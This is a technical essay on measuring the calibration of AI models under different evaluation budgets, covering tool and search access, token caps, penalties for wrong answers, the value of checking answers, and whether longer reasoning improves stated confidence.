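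In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) set much tighter limits, allowing every model at most ten turns and three web searches per question. Every model also gets the same page reader, financial data and filters to block pages that reveal the outcome. They tested four leading commercial models and a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before and after training it on this task. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they report ECE. They also come closer than most to arguing for a rule about access when they explain that they hide the betting market's own probability from every model because showing it would make the test measure "price-copying, not forecasting".

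Their figures support this. With the market price available, every model's Brier score was between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own 0.189. Hiding the price raised the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the small open model's by about 0.04. Without the price, the trained open model beat Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.002, so showing the price to only one of them could easily reverse the order. For a settled question, a web page that states the answer is the equivalent of the market price. A tester who allows search has to decide whether to accept such pages as fair evidence or block them for every model.

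Giving every model equal access to search also means choosing one search engine for all of them, and that choice could favour some models. *ForecastGym* (2026), another forecasting test, therefore compares search providers without looking at outcomes, using measures such as the share of results whose title and snippet contain at least a third of the question's main words. This prevents the tester from choosing an engine, even unintentionally, because it makes a favoured model look good.

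### What equal limits leave unequal

One objection to equal caps is that models still do different amounts of work under them. The table gives averages for some models in Forecast-Dojo, in runs where the model starts fresh at each date. Calls include searches, article reads and Python programs. The last column includes missing forecasts and ones the scoring program couldn't read.

| Model | Calls per forecast | Cost per forecast | Failed forecasts |
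|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 136.6 | $4.45 | 4.49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.3 | $5.85 | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.9 | $2.74 | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.7 | not reported | 19.45% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 16.7 | not reported | 5.52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made eight times as many calls as MiniMax M2.5, and both averaged far fewer than the 400 allowed. Equal limits are reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well a model uses a given allowance, which includes deciding how much to look up. But they don't help a tester compare how well two models judge the same evidence, because the models will have read different articles.

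Failures also affect the score, because Ye and colleagues replace an unreadable forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes. When GPT-5.6 Sol could carry notes from one date to the next, its Brier score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 and its failure rate fell to 0.53%. On forecasts readable in both conditions, the notes made almost no difference (the score was 0.001 worse), so the apparent improvement came mainly from fewer failures. Two models with equally good judgement could likewise score differently if one broke the required format more often.

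A tight limit can also affect some models more than others. In the test by Afifi and colleagues, the untrained open model attempted an average of 3.8 searches per question, although the limit was three. Training reduced this average to 2.25, lowered the model's ECE from 0.185 to 0.128, and raised the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast from 79% to almost 100%. The trained model had practised on more than 2,000 questions under these limits, while the commercial models had no such training. Its lower ECE shows that it was better calibrated under these limits, but some of the advantage may come from familiarity with them.

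A token cap shared by reasoning and answer causes a more serious problem, because a run can reach the cap before it answers. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, using Qwen models that can answer with or without visible reasoning.

| Model | Shared cap (tokens) | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
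| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 512 | 95.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4,096 | 98.0% | 87.5% |

With a cap of 512 tokens, the larger model does slightly better than the smaller one without reasoning, but far worse with reasoning. The larger model's reasoning is longer, so the cap cuts off almost every run. A tester who compared the two models with reasoning under this cap would conclude that the larger one is much worse at simple arithmetic.

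Nie and colleagues split accuracy into the part from runs that finish within the cap and the part from runs that don't. If F(b) is the share that finish within a cap of b tokens, then

Accuracy(b) = F(b) × accuracy of finished runs + (1 − F(b)) × accuracy of cut-off runs

With a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its runs, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the unfinished runs, 31.8% were right, partly because the scoring rule could take the last number in the text as the answer. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569, which matches the table.

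They measured only accuracy, but the effect on calibration could be large. Suppose the tester obtains a confidence of 95% (an invented figure) from every run, finished or not. The overconfidence gap over all runs is then 0.95 − 0.569 = +0.38, which makes the model look very overconfident. If the tester drops the runs that hit the cap, the gap is 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04, and the same model looks slightly underconfident.

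The problem shrinks as the cap grows. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 71.0% on 500 harder mathematics problems with reasoning and 68.6% without it. A tester can also reserve separate tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues propose a method in which a second pass reads the unfinished reasoning and writes an answer without further reasoning. On the harder problems, with 2,048 tokens for reasoning, this method scored 67.2%, against 55.0% for a similar procedure with a shared cap. In a calibration test, reserving tokens this way at least leaves room for the model to state its confidence.

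A further objection is that some limits never occur in real use. Few people who ask a reasoning model for help stop it after 512 tokens, so its confidence at that point matters little to them in practice. But companies do cap output tokens to control cost and delay, as Nie and colleagues point out. If a service stops at 2,048 tokens, testing with that cap also tests the system as people use it.

### Testing the system as people use it

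An assistant's user sees a finished answer, which may depend on a model, a search engine, a code interpreter, a default effort setting and a safety filter. Any of these can make the answer wrong. If the assistant gives a confidence of 90%, the user wants to know how often such answers are right when the whole system is running normally. A closed-book score doesn't measure this, just as a test of a doctor's memory doesn't measure how reliable a diagnosis is after blood tests and a scan.

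Testers who evaluate each system as people use it usually justify this by the task. *PASS-FC* (2025), which describes a system for checking claims, calls search engines unavoidable in real-world fact-checking. Developers also often test models inside software built to help the models use tools well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes search tests in which the software removes old material when the model's working text gets too long and, shortly before the model runs out of turns, prompts it to answer. A tester who turned off such features to make conditions equal would be measuring a setup that nobody intends to use.

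In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models both as people use them, with the tools that their providers officially supply, and without tools. They wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images, each with a settled answer, and every model answered all of them under both conditions. Ten models had web search and a code interpreter, and Gemini 4 Argon had search only. The models could choose whether to use their tools. For the six runs whose request settings are on record, Han and colleagues set no common limit on output tokens or tool calls and left both to the providers.

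All eleven models scored higher with tools. The best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%, while Qwen3.8 Flash improved from 36.6% to 45.5%. But the paired answers contain much more information than the totals. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 547 | 52 |
| Wrong without tools | 53 | 464 |

Its accuracy barely changed, from 53.7% to 53.8%, although 105 answers switched between right and wrong. Separate tests on two different sets of questions couldn't have revealed this. Han and colleagues didn't ask for confidence, but a calibration tester could use the same design and ask for it in both runs. The 52 questions on which the model went from right to wrong would be especially useful, because they would show whether its confidence fell along with its accuracy. (A later section looks at how tools affect confidence.)

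Some answers would change even if the tester repeated the same test. Across all eleven models, 1,150 answers went from wrong to right and 681 from right to wrong. To find out why, Han and colleagues had a language model examine the records of these runs and had experts review its conclusions. They found that tools contributed to 708 of the improvements and 250 of the new errors. The remaining 442 improvements and 431 new errors almost cancel out, as one would expect from random variation between runs.

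Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score in the study, 56.1% with search, but most of its improvement over its score without search may be due to chance. It gained 58 right answers and lost 45 when it had search, yet search played a part in only 4 of the gains and 1 of the losses. Repeating the run without tools would show how much scores vary from run to run, and a paired test of calibration would need the same check.

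### When the product or its sources change

The clearest weakness of testing systems as people use them is that the systems change. A provider can update a model, its default effort or its search tool between two tests, and the tester may have no record of it. Even the records that Han and colleagues kept have gaps. They label GPT-5.5 as running at very high effort but say they can't confirm this for the answers they scored. Those answers come from a file whose name suggests that no effort setting was in use, and 461 of them are right. Another file has 477 right answers. If that file were the proper baseline, the gain from tools would be 69 questions instead of 85.

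Live search results change too, and sometimes so does the correct answer. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial search, asks for a company's share price at the close of the latest trading day. An answer to the same question that was right on 14 September was wrong on the next two test dates. Such a question has a single correct answer only if it specifies a date. SimpleQA avoids this problem by requiring answers that don't change.

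Good sources can also hide poor self-assessment. A model that gives 95% confidence to every answer might be right 40% of the time closed-book, an overconfidence gap of 55 percentage points. With search it might be right 95% of the time, which closes the gap even though its confidence still doesn't depend on what it knows. This serves users well until the search engine fails or they ask about something the web doesn't cover, when the model will still report 95% confidence. A closed-book test reveals this weakness immediately, but a test of the whole system reveals it only if it includes enough questions on which search fails and the tester examines those separately.

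### Where the two views part

The two views differ partly over what the score should judge. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the 1,116 laboratory questions in the run without tools, and Han and colleagues counted every refusal as wrong, which gave it an accuracy of 30.6%. On the 616 questions it did answer, it was right 55.5% of the time. For someone who wants to use the product in a laboratory, the refusals are a real failure and belong in the result. For someone studying how well the model knows what it knows, they say very little, since a refusal comes with no answer and no confidence. (The 55.5% doesn't make it the best model in the test, because the questions it answered may have been easier.)

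The right limits also depend on who will use the result. A researcher testing whether a new training method improves self-knowledge should keep the tools and limits the same before and after training. A person deciding whether to trust an assistant that says it is 90% confident needs results from that assistant at its usual settings. A company choosing between models may care most about what it can get for a fixed price. Equal token caps are a poor guide to that, since in Forecast-Dojo a forecast from GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much as one from Claude Opus 4.8 under the same caps.

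Giving every model equal limits doesn't make a test repeatable. Afifi and colleagues give every model the same tools but search the live web, while Ye and colleagues use a stored archive, so they can give a later model the same documents. Stored documents would also make tests of whole systems easier to repeat, but a product that normally searches the live web would no longer be tested as people use it. Developers tracking calibration across versions will probably accept that drawback. Users deciding how far to trust the current product have more reason to prefer a live test, repeated after each major update.

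## The view that avoidable uncertainty should count against a model

A tester who has fixed a budget still has to decide how to judge a model that leaves most of it unused. Suppose a model with a code interpreter has to count the primes between 10,000 and 11,000. It adjusts a rough estimate, answers 106 and states 60% confidence. If 60% of such answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. But a few lines of code would have given the exact count in under a second, and now the person who asked has to write them or accept the uncertainty. On one view, the 60% should count against the model because the model could easily have removed that uncertainty.

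The view is compatible with the idea that calibration is relative to a budget. Someone who holds it can accept that the 60% is calibrated for the small amount of work the model did, and still object that the model did so little.

### What a check is worth

I. J. Good, whose dynamic probabilities can change through reasoning alone, argued that free analysis never lowers expected utility. Someone who has finished an analysis can still do whatever they would have done without it, so on average the result can't leave them worse off. If a is an action, U(a) its utility and r the result of the analysis, then

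Eᵣ[maxₐ E(U(a) | r)] ≥ maxₐ E(U(a))

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after the analysis, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. They are equal when no possible result would change the choice. Good cautioned that real analysis takes effort, so a sensible reasoner stops when the likely gain from further work would not justify the effort.

Applying this to a model requires a scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining to answer earns nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

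p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for declining, only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 20, it needs to be about 95% confident. With no penalty, it should answer even if it is only guessing.

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, an answer with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If a check would leave the model with an answer that is 98% likely to be right, the expected score rises to 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The check is therefore worth making if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.76 points. The resources needed to run a short program that counts primes are surely worth much less than three quarters of the value of a right answer.

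The value of the same check depends on the penalty:

| Penalty c | Confidence needed to answer | Best expected score at 60% | Expected score at 98% | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 (decline) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 0 (decline) | 0.58 | 0.58 |

A harsher penalty doesn't always make checking more valuable. The value peaks at 0.95 when the penalty is 1.5, where answering and declining have the same expected score for a model at 60% confidence. At a penalty of 49, checking has no value because answering has no higher expected score than declining, even at 98% confidence.

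These figures hold only if the check can replace a wrong answer with a right one, and some checks only show whether the existing answer is right. For example, multiplying two proposed factors of a large number can reveal a mistake but doesn't supply the correct factors. With a perfectly reliable check of this kind, the model would answer in 60% of cases and decline in the rest, for an expected score of 0.60. At a penalty of 1, the check is worth 0.40 instead of 0.76.

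### Longer reasoning when wrong answers cost points

For a reasoning model without tools, the obvious check is to think for longer. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) report an early experiment on how much this helps. They let models decline to answer and penalised wrong answers. They tested two open 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999.

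Jurayj and colleagues used budget forcing to hold the reasoning to budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, in steps of 100. They measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer, rather than by asking the model to state it. At each budget they applied confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.95, and counted an answer as given only if its confidence was above the threshold. They scored the results with three penalties for a wrong answer: 0 (Exam odds), 1 (Jeopardy odds) and 20 (High-Stakes odds).

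With a threshold of 0, both models answered every problem, and their accuracy rose with the budget at similar rates. Their average confidence in right answers also rose, even though the longer runs solved additional problems. At the higher thresholds, the models answered few or no problems on small budgets and more as the budget grew, but the accuracy of the answers they gave sometimes fell.

That fall doesn't have to mean that the extra reasoning did harm. These invented results for 30 problems show how accuracy can drop while the system improves:

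| Budget | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers | Points, penalty 0 | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Large | 20 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 17 | 14 | −43 |

On the small budget, only the easiest problems clear the threshold. The large budget adds 15 answers to harder problems, and 12 of them are right. Accuracy drops from 100% to 85%, but the model gives more than three times as many right answers and scores far better at a penalty of 1. Because the added answers are 80% right, they raise the score only if the penalty is below 4, where c/(1 + c) reaches 80%. At a penalty of 20, they lower it sharply. If the threshold was 0.95, a model that gets 3 of 20 answers wrong is probably overconfident, even if its score has improved.

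The penalties also separated two models that ordinary accuracy did not. At a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores compared with answering everything, but on the larger budgets R1-32B did much better than s1-32B. Its confidence was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (If the confidences were calibrated, the best threshold at this penalty would be 0.5. Jurayj and colleagues don't suggest that 0.95 was the best choice.)

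With only 30 problems, a single answer moves accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, so small differences between budgets mean little. The scores also don't account for the compute used in reasoning, as Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that longer reasoning can raise the score when mistakes lose points, but not whether going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens is worth the extra compute.

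### Whether models check when it pays

A model with tools has to decide when to use them. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions in *To Call or Not to Call*, running seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model did every task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the choice left to the model. The tool's value on a question is the difference between the first two scores, and the third run shows whether the model used the tool where it had value.

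In one task, the models had to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. Another language model broke the descriptions into claims and checked them. These are the factuality scores for four of the models, with the share of questions on which they searched in brackets:

| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
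| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

The models erred in different ways. Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. Qwen searched on nearly every question, which worked well but took far more searches than necessary. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the ideal policy would have, yet scored no better than it did without search, so it seems to have searched on the wrong questions.

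The hindsight column probably exaggerates how much better the models could have done, because it takes the better of two runs for each question and so counts lucky variation between runs as improvement. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran with more randomness than the other models. Wu and colleagues present the column as an upper bound that no real policy could reach.

Some of their results make it hard to apply Good's argument directly to language models. Of the 150 descriptions that GPT-OSS-120B did well without search, 32% got worse when it had to search. Of the 350 it did less well, 44% improved. Good's argument assumes a reasoner who can ignore an unhelpful result, but a model may replace a good answer with a bad one from a web page. Access to a calculator can also make answers worse. On a set of word problems with large numbers, Llama3.2-3B called the calculator 97% of the time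 and got 2% right. When Wu and colleagues allowed it to call the calculator on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. The calculator was free and accurate, but the model often failed to use it properly.

They also tested whether models use limited calls well, with a cap on the number of calls representing their price. The models often exceeded the caps stated in their instructions, and their calls helped less than they would have with the best possible choice of questions. To improve this choice, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each open model's internal activations to predict which questions the model couldn't answer well alone. With searches allowed on at most 40% of the entity questions, the classifier raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-IT's from 0.74 to 0.78. It didn't always help, and it made Mistral perform worse on the word problems.

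The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it ranked all the questions before any calls were made, while the models' own selection was the first questions on which they chose to call. It would be fairer to compare the classifier with a method that checks the answers with the lowest stated confidence, though this method would work only if the model's confidence distinguishes well between correct and incorrect answers.

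### What developers and testers tell models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company wants its models to behave, so the Spec is evidence of OpenAI's aims rather than of what its models do. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible results of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It tells models to be as certain as possible while staying accurate, "using reasoning and tools to improve confidence when appropriate".

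In the Spec's examples, doubt is more acceptable after a model has done some work, or when it has no good way to remove the doubt. A model asked for the population of Paraguay should search the web, and it breaks the rule if it recites an old census figure from memory. A model asked for the MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the word) may say that it isn't sure and recommend a program that can compute it. On a hard competition problem, a model that admits failure after several attempts and offers to keep trying has only "minor issues", but one that declares the problem too hard without trying breaks the rule.

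The Spec doesn't treat avoidable uncertainty as always a fault. A model that isn't confident enough in an answer should use a tool, hedge or explain that it can't answer confidently, but it doesn't have to try the tool first. Models also shouldn't give percentages unless someone requests them, so a calibration test that requires a number measures something users would rarely see. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Spec was updated in December 2025 and again in August 2026, when OpenAI removed guidance for models that predate reasoning and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Some details of the 2025 wording may therefore be out of date.

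Testers can influence the same decision through their instructions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of models' confident guessing on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

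This is the answering rule from above, but with the threshold t chosen first and the penalty c calculated from it. If c = t/(1 − t), then c/(1 + c) = t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers.

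Kalai and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair only if the penalty is stated in the prompt. If it is hidden, which model wins depends on its size, because a higher penalty favors more cautious models. If it is stated, one model could do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers. Testers can then vary the penalty and compare the rates of right and wrong answers without asking for a numerical confidence.

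A stated penalty for wrong answers is not enough for a model to decide whether to check. At 60% confidence and a penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected score than declining, but whether to search first depends on whether the deduction for a search is 0.01 points or 0.90. A test of checking should therefore also state a deduction for every search, such as 0.05 points. The penalty for wrong answers is needed even when the model can search because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find a convincing answer.

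### When an honest "60%" is enough

Suppose one model reports "60%, from memory, without looking it up" and another reports "60%, after finding two reliable sources that disagree". A reader of the first report should probably search, while a reader of the second would probably gain little by searching. This difference is lost if the models report only the 60%. A model that says what it did and did not check has been honest, even if it could have done more.

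A model that honestly reports a missing check still leaves the work to the reader. If a search carries a penalty of 0.01 points for the model and would take the reader time and trouble worth 0.30 points, the model should do it. If the reader already has the right document open, the model may do better to say which figure to look up. A short report of unchecked work can be the best response in that case, but it's a weak excuse when the model could have run a program in a second.

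A tester may also have forbidden the model to check its answer. In a closed-book test such as SimpleQA Verified, a model that can't recall a date has no permitted way to look it up, so a calibrated 60% may be the best report it can give. Counting that uncertainty against the model would penalize it for the tester's decision, and a model that got around the ban would invalidate the test. Whether uncertainty is avoidable therefore depends on what the tester allows. Unused budget by itself is also weak evidence against a model, because further searches are worthwhile only if they are likely to improve the answer enough to justify the resources they use.

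Some questions have fixed answers that take too much computation to find. The digit of pi at position 10³⁰, for example, is far beyond any that has been computed. A model that gives its guess a 10% chance of being right, and declines to answer when a wrong answer loses 1 point, has done nothing wrong. The scoring rule also limits how much computation the model should use. Declining earns 0 and a certain right answer earns 1, so no check can be worth more than 1 point.

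On questions of medium difficulty, a model may not know whether more work will ever produce the answer. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about reasoning models, which may never solve a given problem however long they think. One of its stopping rules therefore predicts whether the current answer matches the one the model would give at its maximum budget, instead of whether it is right. The rules cut reasoning by up to 60% on questions like those used to train the predictors, and by up to 20% on other sets, while preserving performance. An answer can stop changing and still be wrong, so a model that stops at this point may reasonably report 60% confidence.

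### Scoring the decision to check

Calibration doesn't distinguish a sensible decision to stop from a lazy one. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of question. Without checking, the model is right 60% of the time on one kind and 97% of the time on the other. A check raises either figure to 98% but deducts 0.10 points, and a wrong answer deducts 1 point. The model always states the correct probability.

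| Policy | ECE | Brier score | Score before costs | Cost of checks | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 0.135 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Always check | 0 | 0.020 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Check only the answers at 60% | 0 | 0.024 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

ECE is zero for all three policies. The Brier score does penalise the model that never checks, but it slightly favours checking everything. It ignores the cost, and a check that raises confidence from 97% to 98% adds only 0.02 points for a price of 0.10. The net score favours the selective policy:

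Net score = share right − c × share wrong − average cost of the work

The view therefore requires a measure of avoidable loss, which is the best net score available under the permitted budget minus the model's own net score. In the table, this loss is 0.33 for never checking, 0.04 for always checking and zero for the selective policy. A model incurs no avoidable loss for not checking if the tester has banned tools.

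Testers can estimate the loss by running the same questions with and without the check, as Wu and colleagues did. They should compare rules the model could have followed, such as "search whenever confidence is below 80%", and choose the best rule on one set of questions before scoring it on another. Picking the better run for each question after the fact would count luck as avoidable loss. Testers also have to weigh tokens, searches and time against right answers. No weighting is neutral, so it makes sense to report the result under several.

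Avoidable loss supplements calibration but can't replace it, because a model's decision to check an answer depends on its confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but its confidence is 95%. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, that confidence gives an expected score of 0.90 without a check and 0.96 with one. If checking deducts 0.10 from the score, the model will skip the check because the gain looks like 0.06, although the real gain is 0.76. Even a calibrated model has to forecast what a check will achieve before making it. A later section covers how well models forecast their success under a limited budget.

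## Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

Longer reasoning often makes an answer more likely to be right, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the stated confidence more trustworthy. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found better calibration on mathematics and science, but small reasoning models did worse on factual recall and rarely said they didn't know. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argued that past a certain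 point, more reasoning makes calibration worse.

These experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Models | Questions | What varied | A right answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six open reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts | Trivia and multiple-choice exams | Type of model, and reasoning cut short or extended | The reference answer |
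| Mei and colleagues | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Four multiple-choice sets and SimpleQA | Low, medium or high effort | The reference answer |
| Zeng and colleagues | Eight Qwen and DeepSeek models | Mathematics, science, logic and facts | Type of training | The reference answer |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Climate statements and possible carcinogens | Thinking cap, from 0 to 24,576 tokens | The label that experts chose |
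| Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama-3.1-8B | 47 trick questions | Wording of the prompt | The reference answer |

### The same two models with opposite results

Two of the studies tested the same two models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct normally answers after little or no reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from the same family, learned to reason at length by training on text from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Yoon and colleagues found the reasoning model better calibrated on factual questions, but Zeng and colleagues found it worse. The first four rows below come from Yoon's team and the last two from Zeng's. TriviaQA, NonambigQA and FreshQA are, like SimpleQA, sets of factual questions.

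| Questions | Form of the confidence | Accuracy, Instruct | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, Instruct | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Ten labelled bands | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| TriviaQA | Number | 72.0% | 72.1% | 0.195 | 0.184 |
| NonambigQA | Ten labelled bands | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| NonambigQA | Number | 52.4% | 47.7% | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| FreshQA | Percentage | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 |
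| SimpleQA | Percentage | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 |

In the main test by Yoon and colleagues, models chose one of ten bands from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In this format, the reasoning model's ECE on TriviaQA was two thirds lower than its non-reasoning counterpart's, with almost the same accuracy. When the models wrote a plain number instead, most of that advantage disappeared, and on NonambigQA it reversed very slightly. The reversal on NonambigQA was large for another reasoning model, GLM-Z1, whose ECE was 0.306 against 0.217 for its non-reasoning counterpart. The reasoning models still mostly had better Brier scores. Yoon and colleagues treat the plain number as a poor format for both kinds of model, but it is close to the percentage that Zeng and colleagues requested, so the format probably explains a good part of the disagreement.

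Calibration also depends on question difficulty. The R1-Distill model rarely gave a confidence below 55%, whatever the question. This does limited harm on TriviaQA, where the model is right almost three quarters of the time, but it guarantees a very large ECE on the harder SimpleQA.

The two teams also handled missing answers differently. Yoon and colleagues made sure that every response contained an answer and a confidence. Zeng and colleagues let models decline and computed ECE only on the questions they attempted. These are the numbers of "not attempted" replies on SimpleQA and FreshQA together:

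| Model size | Instruction-tuned | Trained on reasoning text | Trained further by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 480 | – | 81 |

The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model declined almost 2,500 questions, and its reasoning counterparts attempted nearly all of them. When Zeng and colleagues compared only the questions that all the models of this size attempted, the difference in ECE shrank. The Instruct model scored 0.591, the R1-Distill model 0.640, and the model with further reinforcement learning 0.600. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the R1-Distill model was right 3.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.717. If it was overconfident throughout, these figures imply a mean confidence of about 75%. Attempting questions without knowing the answers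 would not have been a calibration error if its confidence had been low enough.

Among the largest models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated and more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on shared factual questions, with an ECE of 0.317 against 0.496. The loss of calibration on facts may therefore be a weakness of small models trained to imitate long reasoning, and Zeng and colleagues limit their warning to small models.

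On recent AIME mathematics problems, the R1-Distill model had a much lower ECE than the Instruct model (0.240 against 0.752), but it was also much more accurate (65.7% against 9.7%). If both models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was about 90% and 85% respectively, so R1-Distill's lower ECE came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence.

That makes Yoon and colleagues' trivia results more informative, since accuracy barely changes there. On NonambigQA with labelled bands, GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its counterpart but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Reasoning seems to have improved the model's confidence estimates without making its answers more accurate.

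The paper reports 33 wins, each requiring a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC, but its full tables show only 32. The exception is the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where R1-Distill's ECE was 0.105, worse than its counterpart's 0.094. Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off should give the cleanest comparison, because the weights are the same in both. However, the main results for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical in every column to those for a different model, QwQ, which is probably a copying error. A separate run, in which the models gave only a verbal label, supports the main result. Thinking lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

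*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on problems with several solutions, where a model can be wrong by stopping after it finds one. It measured recall, the share of the solutions that a model found. As the problems became more complex, models with short reasoning stayed highly confident while their recall fell sharply, but models with long reasoning became less confident. Such problems favour longer reasoning, because each further solution a model finds is also evidence that its earlier list was incomplete.

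### More effort from the same model

Comparing two models mixes the effect of reasoning length with the effect of training. Mei and colleagues avoided this by keeping the model fixed and varying its reasoning effort. They ran o3-mini at OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they set the thinking budget to their estimate of the number of tokens for each level.

Deeper reasoning improved calibration as well as accuracy on average across both models and all the test sets. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. Little changed on sets where the models already did well. The exception was SimpleQA, where accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

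The main finding is based partly on how the models' confidence was distributed. At higher effort, the models gave more answers with 85% to 100% confidence, often with no matching rise in accuracy. Accuracy fell for answers in the 90% to 95% range. Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

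This last result is weaker evidence than it seems. When every answer in a set is wrong, ECE equals the mean confidence, which can rise even if the model is perfectly calibrated across all questions. Suppose a model starts with 10% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 10 right. With more reasoning, it reaches 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 45 of those right. It stays at 10% on the other 50 and gets 5 right. It is calibrated on the full 100 both times. But of the 50 questions it still gets wrong, 5 now have a confidence of 90% and 45 have 10%, so the mean is 18%. If the model also got these 50 wrong the first time, ECE on them has risen by 8 points.

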